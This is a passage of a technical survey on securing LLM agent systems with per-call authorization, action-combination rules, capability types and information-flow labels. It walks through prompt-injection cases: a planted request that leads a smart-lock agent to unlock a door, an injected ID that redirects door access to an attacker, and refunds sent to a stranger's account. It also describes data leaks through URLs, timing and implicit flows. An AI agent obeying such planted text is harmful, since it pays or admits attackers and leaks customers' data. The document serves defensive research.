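Suppose the triage agent gives the refund agent a valid token for refunds of up to 50 euros, and `issue_refund` takes an order number, an amount and a destination account. A stranger writes to the shop, saying that order 1042 never arrived and asking for the refund to go to a new bank account. The message contains no hidden command, so it passes screening. The refund agent then calls `issue_refund` with order 1042, 45 euros and the stranger's account.

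The screen ran before the refund, the token is genuine, and the amount, 45, is below the limit of 50, but the shop has paid someone who never bought anything. The token gave the refund agent permission to issue refunds in general, but no check established that it was allowed to issue this particular refund.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes capability gating from per-call authorization. Capability gating determines which tools an agent can call. ("Capability" here means a place on the agent's tool list, not a token.) Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call, with its argument values, may go ahead for this user in this session. Checking the call against the tool's schema, which specifies the type of each argument, is not enough to authorize it. That check can reject a number where the account should be text, but it accepts a stranger's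 account that is well formed.

### The confused deputy as a condition on permissions

Siu and colleagues define the confused deputy using a set R of permissions, where (s, r) ∈ R means that s may access r. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a target for an authenticated user and

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

In their example, a user asks for all employees' salaries. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it runs the query.

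For refunds, the result depends on what counts as the target. If the target is `issue_refund` itself, every refund meets the condition, because no customer may call the function directly. If the target is "a refund of order 1042 to account X", the buyer may have a claim to it when X is the account that paid, and the stranger has no claim. The condition then separates the two cases, but R needs entries for individual orders and accounts, many of which don't exist until the system is running.

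An outsider can also supply a value used in a legitimate request. In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe contains an instruction about which payment method to use. They count this as a violation even though, by their own account, the purchase serves the user's task. Their combined definition of a secure action is looser. Its condition on sources accepts an outsider's instruction whenever the action serves the task, so that condition would allow this purchase.

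### A search agent and a front door

An agent with no dangerous tools can still exploit one that has them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a system with a smart-lock agent. The user installs a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent can't operate the lock, but the framework broadcasts its message to every agent, and the smart-lock agent opens the door. A search agent without hidden instructions can cause the same result if it retrieves a page containing the request.

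Their defence, SEAgent, records each run as a graph and checks its paths against a set of rules. The rule for this case blocks any call to a tool above low sensitivity if an unverified agent appears earlier on the path. It prevented the unlocking, but this was a single example, because the researchers had no large benchmark for such attacks. On AgentDojo, where one agent works alone, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases without a defence and in none with SEAgent.

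SEAgent's standard rules mostly use paths and fixed labels rather than argument values. Such rules can miss attacks that change only an argument, like one that Ji and colleagues ran against CaMeL, a defence that fixes its plan before reading untrusted text. In that attack, a homeowner asks the agent to give door access to a daughter whose ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker has added text to the message that supplies a different ID, so the agent runs the right tools in the right order and grants the attacker access.

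A rule about paths can stop this only by refusing every grant of access that follows an outside message, including the daughter's. SEAgent's rule language can also match arguments against text patterns, but someone has to write those rules, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches.

### What three frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic examined whether the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit (which connects agents to the payment company Stripe) compares a call's argument values with a policy after the model proposes the call and before the tool runs.

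In LangChain and LangGraph, the program looks up the tool's name in a table, usually checks the types of the arguments, and runs the function. Developers can attach callbacks, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably stop the call. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and accepts limited-scope keys. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency, customer and other values the model supplied.

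All three frameworks limit which tools an agent can use, but none checks argument values against a policy by default. They leave it to developers to add that check. Mellafe Zuvic presents the finding as a reason to strengthen the defaults, not as a newly discovered vulnerability. The audit covers particular versions of the code and excludes any checks that Stripe's remote server may perform.

To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain tool that changes a merchant's payout account. The test used a fixed output, in place of a manipulated model, to request a switch to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal code made the change on a simulated payment system, and a companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result.

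Some models attempt unauthorised calls more often than others. In a companion test, 12 cheaper models attempted one in 60.3% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. The attacks presented the dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. All the attacks came from one person's collection, so the averages are a rough guide to the risk elsewhere.

### ScopeGate's order of checks

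Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that uses no language model and examines each proposed call before the tool runs. It applies its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure.

| Stage | Condition for continuing | A call that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | the policy lists the tool | a misspelled tool name |
| Authorization | every restricted argument is on its list of allowed values | an unknown destination account |
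| Money ceiling | the amount is a finite number from zero up to the ceiling | 500 euros under a ceiling of 50 |
| Idempotency | the trusted session data contain a key for this request | a payment without a key |
| Default deny | every earlier stage succeeded without an error | a call that crashes the checker |

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate checks only that the key is present, so the payment service still has to detect the repeat.

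An early version of the money check rejected amounts greater than 50, which let NaN through. NaN ("not a number") is a special value in computer arithmetic, and any test of whether it is greater than something else comes out false. The check was therefore changed to accept an amount only if it is a finite number within the range.

ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared attacks, which included invisible characters, look-alike letters and arguments of the wrong type. In another test, a language model proposed calls for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed. It also made 9 malformed calls and 2 harmless calls, and ScopeGate allowed the harmless ones. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 calls in a test of legitimate use.

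One independent researcher designed ScopeGate, wrote the attacks and ran the tests. Most of these results follow from the design, because ScopeGate checks the account against a list and rejects it if it isn't there, however persuasive the model's reasoning was. The tests with strange inputs are more informative because they can expose programming mistakes, as the NaN case did.

### Values that depend on one another

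ScopeGate compares each argument with its own list, which suits a merchant with one verified account but doesn't suit refunds. The shop's customers have thousands of accounts. If the list includes them all, an attacker who once bought a pair of socks can receive the refund for somebody else's order. The shop needs a rule that connects two arguments:

destination = the account that paid for the order

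*ToolFence* (2026) describes a policy that can express such a connection. For each argument, the policy fixes the value in advance, requires it to come from a named field in the result of an earlier tool call, or lets the model choose it. The shop could require the destination to come from the payment field that `read_order` returned for the same order.

A simpler fix is to remove the destination from the tool's arguments. The function would receive an order number and an amount, then look up the account that paid for the order. An attacker could still cause an undeserved refund, but the money would go to that account.

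Limits on amounts also need to account for earlier calls, because ten refunds of 50 euros each satisfy a per-call ceiling of 50 euros. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language that counts how much of each permission earlier calls have used. Before each call, a program partly verified in the proof assistant Lean checks the actual argument values and deducts from the remaining quota. A failed call still uses up quota, since the tool may have acted before it failed.

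Counting makes policies harder to change safely. Adapted to refunds, one of their examples begins with two permissions, which the program searches in order:

1. Refund order B once.
2. Refund order A once.

Suppose an agent has two single-use refund permissions, the first for order B and the second for order A. It can refund A and then B. If the developer widens permission 1 to cover either order, a refund of A uses permission 1 because it comes first in the list. The legitimate refund of B then fails, since permission 2 covers only A, but a harmful second refund of A succeeds.

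One method checks a policy change before deployment by comparing the old and new permissions step by step. If the new policy can match every successful call under the old one, and the remaining quotas stay in a suitable relation, every old workflow still works. On 51 policy changes that the researchers wrote, the method certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota from one refund to two preserves every old workflow but also lets the agent pay twice.

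Human approval has to apply to exact values too. If a manager approves a refund of 20 euros and the agent can reuse that approval for 45, the approval doesn't restrict the amount. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) ties a confirmation to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the complete call, so changing any argument invalidates the confirmation. *APPA* (2026) also limits each decision to the exact call, so an agent can't replay the decision or redirect the authority.

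### Permitted actions that cause harm together

Even checking every value can miss harm that results from two calls together. An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. Each call can be legitimate on its own, but the two combined can leak a document.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a rule about combinations. The developer sorts tools into action types, such as "read" and "send externally", and writes a set X of forbidden pairs. During a session, the system keeps a set H of the types that agents have already used. It allows a new action of type t only if

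there is no u in H with {u, t} ∈ X

The accompanying theorem assumes that every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair of action types, and that X contains such a pair for each outcome. Under these assumptions, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. Such a sequence would have to include both actions of some pair in X, but the system would have refused the later action because the earlier one was already in H.

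The proof also requires that X stay fixed during the session and that the system decide on one action at a time. If two agents act in parallel, each could pass the check before the system records the other's action.

Some leaks involve no forbidden pair of action types. For example, an agent could read a document, write its contents to a second file, and send that file to a colleague. Forbidding every internal send that follows a read would stop ordinary work, so Muruaga also allows rules against ordered sequences of three or more types. The system refuses any action that would complete a forbidden sequence, even if other actions come in between.

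Muruaga tested the pairs on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks through tool results. All 544 attempts to steal data would succeed without a defence, but none succeeded with the full set of pairs. Removing one pair raised the success rate to 39.9%. Of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm, 60.4% still succeeded, because each needed only one permitted action, which only a check on its arguments could have stopped.

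These rules also block useful work. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks in AgentDojo, the full system reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approvals, and by 13.9 points without them. Like ScopeGate, the system is the work of one independent researcher, who also wrote the restrictions for each benchmark.

In the support system, forbidding the combination of `read_order` and `open_page` would stop the research agent from putting a home address into a URL, but it would also stop the agent from reading an order and then looking up the parcel, which is its main job. Forbidding the combination of `open_page` and `issue_refund` is more practical, though staff would have to handle refunds that depend on the delivery page.

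Session length also matters, because Muruaga's system allows an attack that reads data in one session and sends it in the next. If the shop started a new session with every customer message, an attacker could split the two actions across two messages.

For each pair of actions, a static checker can search in advance for a path that contains both, including paths that continue into later turns of the same session. If no such path exists, no modelled run can combine the two actions. If one does, the developer can remove it or rely on the runtime rule.

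### A destination that outsiders can read

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) combines narrowing grants with a check on every transfer of data. Each grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the data labels the holder may carry, and the permitted operations and destinations. The monitor allows an action only if it meets all of these terms and nobody has revoked the grant or any grant it came from.

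Their Proposition 1 describes a leak that such a monitor can't prevent. It applies to any monitor that decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, and ignores the content and quantity of the data. For any destination that an active grant permits and that outsiders can observe, some run delivers secret content there with the monitor's permission.

The proof compares two messages that differ only in content. The first is harmless, and the monitor allows it. The second contains a secret. The monitor receives the same information in both cases, so it allows the second message too, and an outsider reads the secret.

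In the support system, `open_page` sends data to such a destination. The research agent may put details from the order record in a URL because it needs the parcel number to find the delivery page. If the whole record has one label, the monitor can't distinguish a URL containing the parcel number from one containing the customer's home address.

The proposition is stated for arbitrary secrets, but its proof holds the labels fixed. If the home address had its own label, and the agent could neither remove nor falsify it, a grant for parcel numbers alone would exclude the address. The result therefore covers any secret whose label the grant already allows, and every secret if an agent can declare its own labels. Tran-Truong and colleagues include false label declarations in their tests, although they recommend that trusted software assign the labels.

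In a test with multi-turn conversations, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without a defence and in 9 with DelegateGuard. All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's legitimate output is a comment that outsiders can read. The legitimate task still succeeded in all 45 matching runs without an attack.

They also compared defences on 26 attacks designed to stay mostly within the agent's authority. DelegateGuard let three secrets out, again through code review. A monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak but blocked four of five legitimate transfers, because those were supposed to contain the protected data.

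A mistake in the grant can matter more than the monitor's design. When the researchers added one unnecessary external destination to the initial grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded because the monitor correctly enforced a policy that was too broad.

Restricting the content of a call can reduce the leak that the proposition describes. Suppose `open_page` accepted only a twelve-digit parcel number and built the URL itself. A manipulated agent could still encode data in the digits, but each request would carry at most about 40 bits. Limiting the number of requests would then cap the total data leaked through the digits.

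### What the graph can prove about the value check

Although a static checker can't determine in advance which account a refund will go to, it can prove that the value check runs before every refund and that no model output can change the policy the check enforces.

The deletion test can check the order of events if the value check replaces the screening node. The target should be the request to the payment service rather than `issue_refund`, because another function may also have the payment key. The checker must also follow the arguments from the value check to that request. If a later line of code replaces the checked account with one from the model's message, the wrong person gets paid even though the check ran on every path. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* avoids this by passing on only the arguments it has examined.

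Developers can't assume their code already contains such checks. Cui's analyser found signs of a safeguard at 12.88% of the security-sensitive operations it listed. Many of the other operations may not need one, but a proof has to start from a check that someone can identify in the code.

To protect the policy, the checker follows the data edges forward from every model output. If it reaches anything the value check uses to decide, a manipulated model may be able to change the rule that should restrain it.

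Suppose the value check compares the destination with the bank account in the customer's record. The triage agent has a tool called `update_customer`, which it uses to correct addresses but which can also change the account. The stranger asks for the account to be updated in one message and requests a refund in the next. The value check passes, because the two accounts now match. The search would have exposed this route:

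```
triage's output -> update_customer -> customer record -> value check
```

The shop could stop the tool from writing to that field. It could also compare the destination with the original payment record, which no agent can edit.

Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from model output, directly or indirectly. The rule applies when someone writes the policy, when a session starts and when the program refreshes its settings. In *ToolFence*, by contrast, a separate language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool definitions before any untrusted text can reach it. This approach, like the policies in MasDrift, suits a user who owns the accounts, but not a shop whose customers write the requests.

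The search covers only the program and the data it uses. If an employee asks a chatbot to draft the list of verified accounts and pastes the answer into a settings file, the graph contains no edge from the chatbot to the policy. Besides a proof about its code, the shop would therefore need a rule for its staff.

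## Checking capabilities in agent-written code before it runs

Some agents write a short program that calls several tools, loops over the results and branches on them, instead of calling tools one at a time. The model writes this program during the run, so nobody can analyse it before deployment. The operator can still set rules in advance and have a compiler check each program before it runs, rejecting any whose types show a forbidden capability.

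### Capture sets

For this to work, a type has to show what a piece of code can do to the outside world. As in an object-capability language, a capability here is a program value, such as a file handle. The programming language Scala 3 has an experimental feature, capture checking, that adds a capture set to a type, listing the capabilities that a value of that type may use.

Suppose `f` is a capability to write to one file:

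```scala
(s: String) => f.write(s)       // String ->{f} Unit
(s: String) => s.toUpperCase    // String -> String
```

The comments give the types. The first function takes text and writes it to the file, so its type carries `{f}` (`Unit` means it returns nothing of interest). The second function only computes a new string, so its capture set is empty, which makes it a pure function.

A capture set may list more capabilities than the code ends up using, but never fewer. Writing T^C for a type T with capture set C, the main rule is

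if C ⊆ D, then T^C <: T^D

where <: means that a value of the left type is acceptable wherever the program expects the right one. If a tool expects a `String -> String`, the compiler accepts the lower function. It would reject a function that returned the same text but also wrote it to `f`, because {f} is not a subset of the empty set.

The extra check takes little time. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that it accounted for less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library.

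### Data that only pure functions can touch

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, apply capture checking to agents in a system called TACIT. The agent sends TACIT pieces of Scala code, and TACIT compiles each piece and runs it only if it passes. The design assumes that the agent's model, which may run in somebody else's cloud, is hostile and must never read secret data. Files in designated folders therefore reach the agent's code inside a wrapper:

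```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`T` and `U` stand for any types. The agent can transform the contents with `map`, which accepts only pure functions and returns the result in another wrapper. Taking the contents out requires a further capability that the agent never receives.

If the shop wrapped its order records, the research agent could write the second line below but not the third:

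```scala
val record: Classified[Order] = read_order(1042)
record.map(o => o.address.toUpperCase)         // accepted
record.map(o => open_page(site + o.address))   // rejected
```

The third line would put the customer's home address in a URL. The compiler rejects it because `open_page` uses the network capability, so the function isn't pure. It would reject a URL containing the parcel number for the same reason, so the shop would have to let `read_order` return that number outside the wrapper.

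If the agent prints a wrapped value, it sees only a row of asterisks, while a separate channel shows the real contents to the human user. In the support system, that user is a customer, who could ask for somebody else's order and read it on that channel. The shop would therefore have to send the channel's output to its staff instead.

To work with the meaning of a secret text, the agent can pass the wrapped text to a second, trusted model, whose answer also comes back wrapped. For example, the agent can request a summary of a confidential report without reading the report or the summary.

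The wrapper can also keep hostile text away from the agent. If `open_page` returned `Classified[String]`, the research agent's model would never read the planted sentence. A false price on the page couldn't set the amount of a refund either, because `issue_refund` takes ordinary values, but no legitimate refund could depend on the page. TACIT's own network functions return ordinary text, so a developer has to wrap it. Otherwise, the compiler will accept code that issues a refund because of a planted sentence, as long as that code holds the capability to pay.

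### Capabilities that expire with their block

TACIT hands out most capabilities for the length of one block of code. An agent that needs files asks for a folder and receives a file-system capability, which becomes invalid when the block ends. The shop could treat payments in the same way:

```scala
with_refund(1042) { pay =>
  () => pay.issue(45)      // rejected
}
```

The block returns the inner function without calling it, so whoever receives it could make the payment later. The compiler rejects this because the function's type, `() ->{pay} Unit`, includes a capability that exists only inside the block. Unlike a leftover payment token, such a capability can't outlive its task. Wrapped data may leave the block and stay available in later turns of the conversation, still wrapped.

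The compiler can't determine which file name a string will contain when the program runs, so TACIT checks at run time that each path lies inside the folder the agent asked for.

### The trusted parts

Ordinary Scala has features that could erase a capture set, such as a type cast that relabels a `String ->{f} Unit` as a pure function. TACIT compiles the agent's code in safe mode, a restricted language mode that forbids unchecked casts and runtime reflection (looking up parts of a program by name while it runs). Safe mode also limits which library code the agent can use.

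The guarantee still depends on the compiler, the runtime, TACIT's library and the trusted model. The library and its supporting code come to about 1,000 lines of Scala. A library author can mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from the restrictions, and the compiler does not check that the module is safe. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache that stores earlier results in memory. It changes hidden state, which a pure function may not do, but this is harmless if the cache only returns what the function would have computed. Someone has to verify that condition by hand or with a separate proof.

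A related risk is an effect that the library doesn't declare. TACIT lets agent code call the trusted model without any capability, so the compiler treats the call as pure. That is safe only if the model's server keeps nothing from one request to the next, and types can't be used to verify this.

The compiler also cannot control what programs outside Scala do once they start. An agent can ask for permission to run named commands, and if those included `cat`, which prints a file, the agent could read a secret file as plain text without going through the wrapper. The library has a strict mode that blocks `cat` and similar commands, and Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only a few commands and using an additional sandbox.

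Types don't track how long code runs. A pure function could run for a long time if the first digit of a secret is 7 and stop at once otherwise, and the agent could measure the wait. Each such call can leak a bit, and the type doesn't limit the number of calls. Error messages could leak more, so TACIT catches errors at run time and hides their text from the agent.

### The safety tests

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a software project with a folder of passwords, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injection attacks, and added 11 tasks in which the user asks for the secrets, sometimes posing as an administrator. Each model ran the resulting 131 trials twice, once with the wrapper and once without it.

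| Trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output | With wrapper | Without wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections (120) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious users (11) | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all (131) | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections (120) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious users (11) | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, all (131) | 100% | 91.6% |

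MiniMax M2.5 did badly against malicious users, but the totals obscure this because most trials were injections, and few of those worked on either model. The design predicts the perfect scores seen with the wrapper, so those trials mainly test for mistakes in the implementation. The scores cover only the agent's output, and the separate channel may still show a secret to the user.

The wrapper didn't reduce the share of ordinary tasks that either model completed. Sonnet completed 99.2% with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may be due to the test itself, since Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

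The researchers also moved the four standard AgentDojo settings to TACIT and ran them with two models. One of roughly 1,900 attacks counted as a success. A user had asked for a booking at one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo's scoring checks the text for the other hotel's name. Odersky and colleagues attribute the result to the scoring, which is reasonable because their policy allows public reviews to reach the user.

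This port may use a looser wrapper than the main library. The listed signature of its `sendMoney` function includes no capability, and the agent's instructions cover side effects inside `map`. If the compiler treats `sendMoney` as pure, the types don't stop a payment made inside the wrapper, and the protection comes from hiding the attacker's text from the agent's model.

### The cost of writing typed programs

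On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, agents that wrote Scala for TACIT scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than agents that called tools in the usual way, across three models and two settings. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five faults.

The signatures listed for τ²-bench include no capabilities, so the result shows that models can write typed Scala, but not that they can work within tight capability limits. On the AgentDojo port with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks, while CaMeL, which tracks data while a plan runs, had completed 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two completed similar shares of office tasks, and TACIT completed far more travel tasks.

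### Giving a sub-agent fewer capabilities

Odersky and colleagues say that an outer agent could give a sub-agent some of its own capabilities, and that the compiler would reject any sub-agent code that used any others. They leave a full multi-agent evaluation to future work.

In the support system, the triage agent might hold `orders`, `web` and `refunds`. It could require the research agent's code to have the type

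`String ->{orders, web} String`

Code that also used `refunds` would have a larger capture set and fail to compile. The compiler applies the subset rule of token chains before the code runs, but only within one program. A handoff to another company's service would still need a token.

In the parcel case, withholding `refunds` from the research agent isn't enough, because it acts through the refund agent. Odersky and colleagues suggest treating the channel between two agents as a capability too. If the research agent's capture set contains no channel to the refund agent, it can't make that handoff. It can still return text to the triage agent, and a sentence planted in that text might lead the triage agent to start a refund.

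A developer can use these types in the delegation graph by making each agent's generated code a single node, with an edge to every tool and channel in its permitted capture set. The graph then covers programs that no model has written yet, as long as the compiler is sound and the library declares every effect. However, a capture set is unordered, so it shows that a program may use both `screen` and `issue_refund` but not which comes first.

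### LACUNA and holes in a program

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, makes the agent's code part of the surrounding program. A developer writes `agent[T](task)` wherever the program needs a value of type T. When execution reaches that point, the model writes code to supply the value. The compiler checks this code as if the developer had typed it there. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and another try.

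The variables in scope at the hole are the agent's permissions. With capture checking on, code can perform an effect only if the matching capability is in scope.

The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Suppose the refund agent writes a program that pays 45 euros and then builds the reply to the customer, but the code for the reply contains a type error. In a language that finds such errors only during execution, the program might make the payment and then fail, and a retry could pay again. LACUNA rejects the program before the payment. Failures that type checking can't detect, such as a lost connection, can still interrupt a program halfway.

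The generated code can contain further `agent` calls. By default, a nested call sees everything its parent sees, plus whatever the parent's code has defined so far. That helps with the work but is risky for delegation, because a sub-agent that reads web pages would also have `refunds` in scope if its parent did. The developer can define a separate function that receives only what the sub-agent should have:

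```scala
def research(orders: Orders^, web: Web^, task: String): String =
  agent[String](task)
```

Code inside this function cannot access the parent's local variables. But a model also writes the parent's code, and it could bypass the function by writing a nested call directly. If `refunds` must never be available to an agent that has read a web page, the developer has to keep `refunds` and that agent out of the same scope.

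In LACUNA's version of the AgentDojo tests, 8 of about 1,900 attacks succeeded. Zhao and colleagues note that the type system can't block an attacker who steers a model into misusing a capability it needs for its task.

Performance also dropped more than in TACIT's tests. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as "on par", despite the 14-point gap. In the retail setting, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs the model wrote. In one setting, it rejected 89% of the programs written by the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which made little progress there. Rejected code does no harm, but the rejections may leave a customer waiting a long time for an answer.

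### Effect types in Haskell

Language-Based Agent Control uses Haskell, where a program's type limits the effects it can have. A program of type `Int` can only compute a number, while general input and output require the type `IO`. Zhou and colleagues have the developer define a narrower effect type with a short list of operations. A program of that type can combine those operations freely but can't call anything that needs `IO`.

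They pair this with types that only one module can construct, which would solve a problem from the value check on refunds. Suppose the shop's module offers two functions:

```haskell
check_refund :: Order -> Amount -> Account -> Maybe CheckedRefund
issue_refund :: CheckedRefund -> ShopIO ()
```

`Maybe` means that the check can reject a refund. The agent's code has no other way to obtain a `CheckedRefund`, so every refund it issues has passed the check. The code also can't change the account between the check and the payment. But it could pass the same `CheckedRefund` to `issue_refund` twice. Zhou and colleagues mention linear types, which can limit a value to a single use, as a possible extension.

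They tested the idea on an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries fetched from DBLP, a computer-science database. None of its 925 citations had wrong authors, years or identifiers, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

A sub-agent inherits its parent's effect type, so a call inside a `ShopIO` program must produce a `ShopIO` program. The parent can impose a stricter type but not a looser one. As in LACUNA, the type does not narrow by default.

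In a harsher test based on AgentDojo, the researchers assumed that every injection works, so whenever a sub-agent read planted text, they replaced its instructions with that text. They ran each of four models seven times on 105 combinations of task and attack, for 735 runs per model. No attacks succeeded with the policies on, compared with between 114 and 310 per model with them off. The policies also reduced the number of tasks each model completed, from between 494 and 558 to between 294 and 351. These policies track where data came from and check it while the program runs, so the result supports language-based control in general more than it supports checking before execution.

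### What each system proves

Zhou and colleagues prove a theorem about their approach. Let traces(e) be the set of all sequences of outside effects that a program e can produce. A property P belongs to a type t if

⊢ e : t implies P(traces(e))

for every ordinary program e, where ⊢ e : t means that e passes the type checker with type t. The theorem is that P still holds when programs may contain agent calls.

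1. Replace each agent call with an ordinary function that asks the model for a program, type-checks the answer, and runs it if it passes.
2. The answer may contain more agent calls. Each has a lower limit on nesting, so the same replacement works for them, down to a limit of zero, where a call returns nothing.
3. The result is an ordinary program with the same type and the same traces. P holds for it, so P holds for the original.

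The theorem extends to agent-written programs only the guarantees that the language and its libraries already provide. If `check_refund` approves the wrong account, those programs will pay the wrong account too.

| | TACIT | LACUNA | Language-Based Agent Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Scala 3 | Scala 3 | Haskell |
| What the types state | which capabilities a value may use | the result wanted; capabilities if capture checking is on | which kind of effect a program may have |
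| What a sub-agent can do | a subset of the parent's capabilities (proposed, not evaluated) | everything in scope at the call | the parent's kind of effect, or less |
| Basis for the guarantee | proofs about capture checking | the compiler's soundness; about 400 test cases | a theorem that extends the language's guarantees to agents |

The basic theory of capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode's guarantees still need to be proved. Two later papers prove related results in Lean. *System Capybara* (2026) proves that a well-typed program produces only effects that its recorded capabilities authorise. The proof covers a small core language, so it does not rule out mistakes in the Scala compiler or TACIT's library.

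*Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends capture checking so that a type can exclude a whole kind of capability, and proves the extension safe. The shop could use this to deny the research agent every capability that makes payments. The ban would also cover any payment tool the shop adds later, as long as someone classifies it correctly.

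## Tracking trust and secrecy labels across handoffs

Capture sets record what a piece of code can do, but not whose text it acts on, so a planted sentence can still cause a refund through the triage agent. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling the data and checking the label when the data reach a tool that could do harm.

### Four labels and a rule for combining them

Most of these systems use a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976, in which the labels form a lattice. A lattice has an order, which states where data may go, and a rule for combining any two labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents with two distinctions, trusted or untrusted and public or private, which give four labels:

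```
          untrusted, private
            /            \
 untrusted, public    trusted, private
            \            /
           trusted, public
```

Data may flow only upwards along the lines. Trusted, public data can go anywhere. Private data can't go to a public place, and untrusted data can't go where the program requires trusted data. The notation l ⊑ m means that data labelled l may flow to a place labelled m.

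The join l ⊔ m is the lowest label to which both l and m may flow. A text made from two sources is therefore untrusted if either source is untrusted, and private if either is private:

(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)

A shop with many customers needs more than one "private" label. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list who may read the data. Joining two of these labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ana and the staff may read one order record, and Ben and the staff may read another, only the staff may read a summary of both. A trust label can list everyone who may have written the data, and joining two trust labels combines their lists.

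### Flows that copy nothing

In an explicit flow, the program copies data, as when the research agent puts a home address in a URL. In an implicit flow, the program's next step depends on the data. If the agent opens one page for expensive orders and another for cheap ones, the site's owner learns something about the order even though no private text has left the shop.

Implicit flows are easy to miss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that the interpreter that runs CaMeL's Python plans overlooks some of them. Their example comes from a fault that researchers have known since the 1970s. Adapted to the shop, it looks like this:

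```python
flag = True
answer = True
if order.value > 500:
    flag = False
if flag:
    answer = False
if answer:
    open_page(site + "/expensive")
```

Suppose `order.value` is private and the interpreter raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it inside a private branch.

| | Value above 500 | Value of 500 or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first `if` | `flag` is false, private | `flag` is true, public |
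| After the second `if` | `answer` is true, public | `answer` is false, public |
| At the third `if` | the page opens | the page stays closed |

When the value is above 500, the program skips the line `answer = False`, so `answer` keeps its public label even though it reveals a private fact. The interpreter then allows the visit.

A static analysis avoids the mistake because it covers both branches. It marks `answer` as private if any assignment to it depends on a private condition, even if a particular run skips that assignment. Dorothy and Peter Denning's 1977 paper, *Certification of programs for secure information flow*, described an analysis of this kind that was simple enough to include in most compilers of the time. Such an analysis can prove that a program's public results don't depend on its confidential inputs.

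An interpreter that checks only the branch it runs can instead stop the program whenever it is about to change a public variable inside a private branch. Here it would stop at `flag = False`. Someone who notices that the program stopped still learns one bit, but the page doesn't open.

### A model call joins everything in its context

An analyser can follow a variable through Python code, but no one can follow a sentence through a language model. The model may copy the sentence, paraphrase it or let it influence the choice of tool. Costa and colleagues therefore give each reply the join of the labels of everything the model received:

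ℓ(reply) = ℓ(m₁) ⊔ ℓ(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(m_k)

where m₁ to m_k are the messages in the context. The rule covers the answer text, the choice of tool and the tool's arguments. A tool result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool may have read.

The rule is sound but often too strict, since most replies depend on only part of the context. One published alternative identifies the messages that influenced a reply, then queries the model again with only those messages, so the new reply needs only their labels.

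*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also narrows the labels. The system turns the record of a run into a graph, infers which earlier results each new action depended on, and checks the labels along those edges. In AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate to 3% and task completion by about 1%. However, if the system misses a dependency, a planted sentence could influence an action through it without passing on its label, so these checks can't support a proof.

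### Labels in the parcel case

Suppose the shop treats a customer's message as trusted and public once it passes screening. The customer quotes the parcel number, and the research agent opens the delivery page before reading the order.

| Event | Label of the new text | Research agent's context afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| triage hands over the message | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| `open_page` returns the page | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
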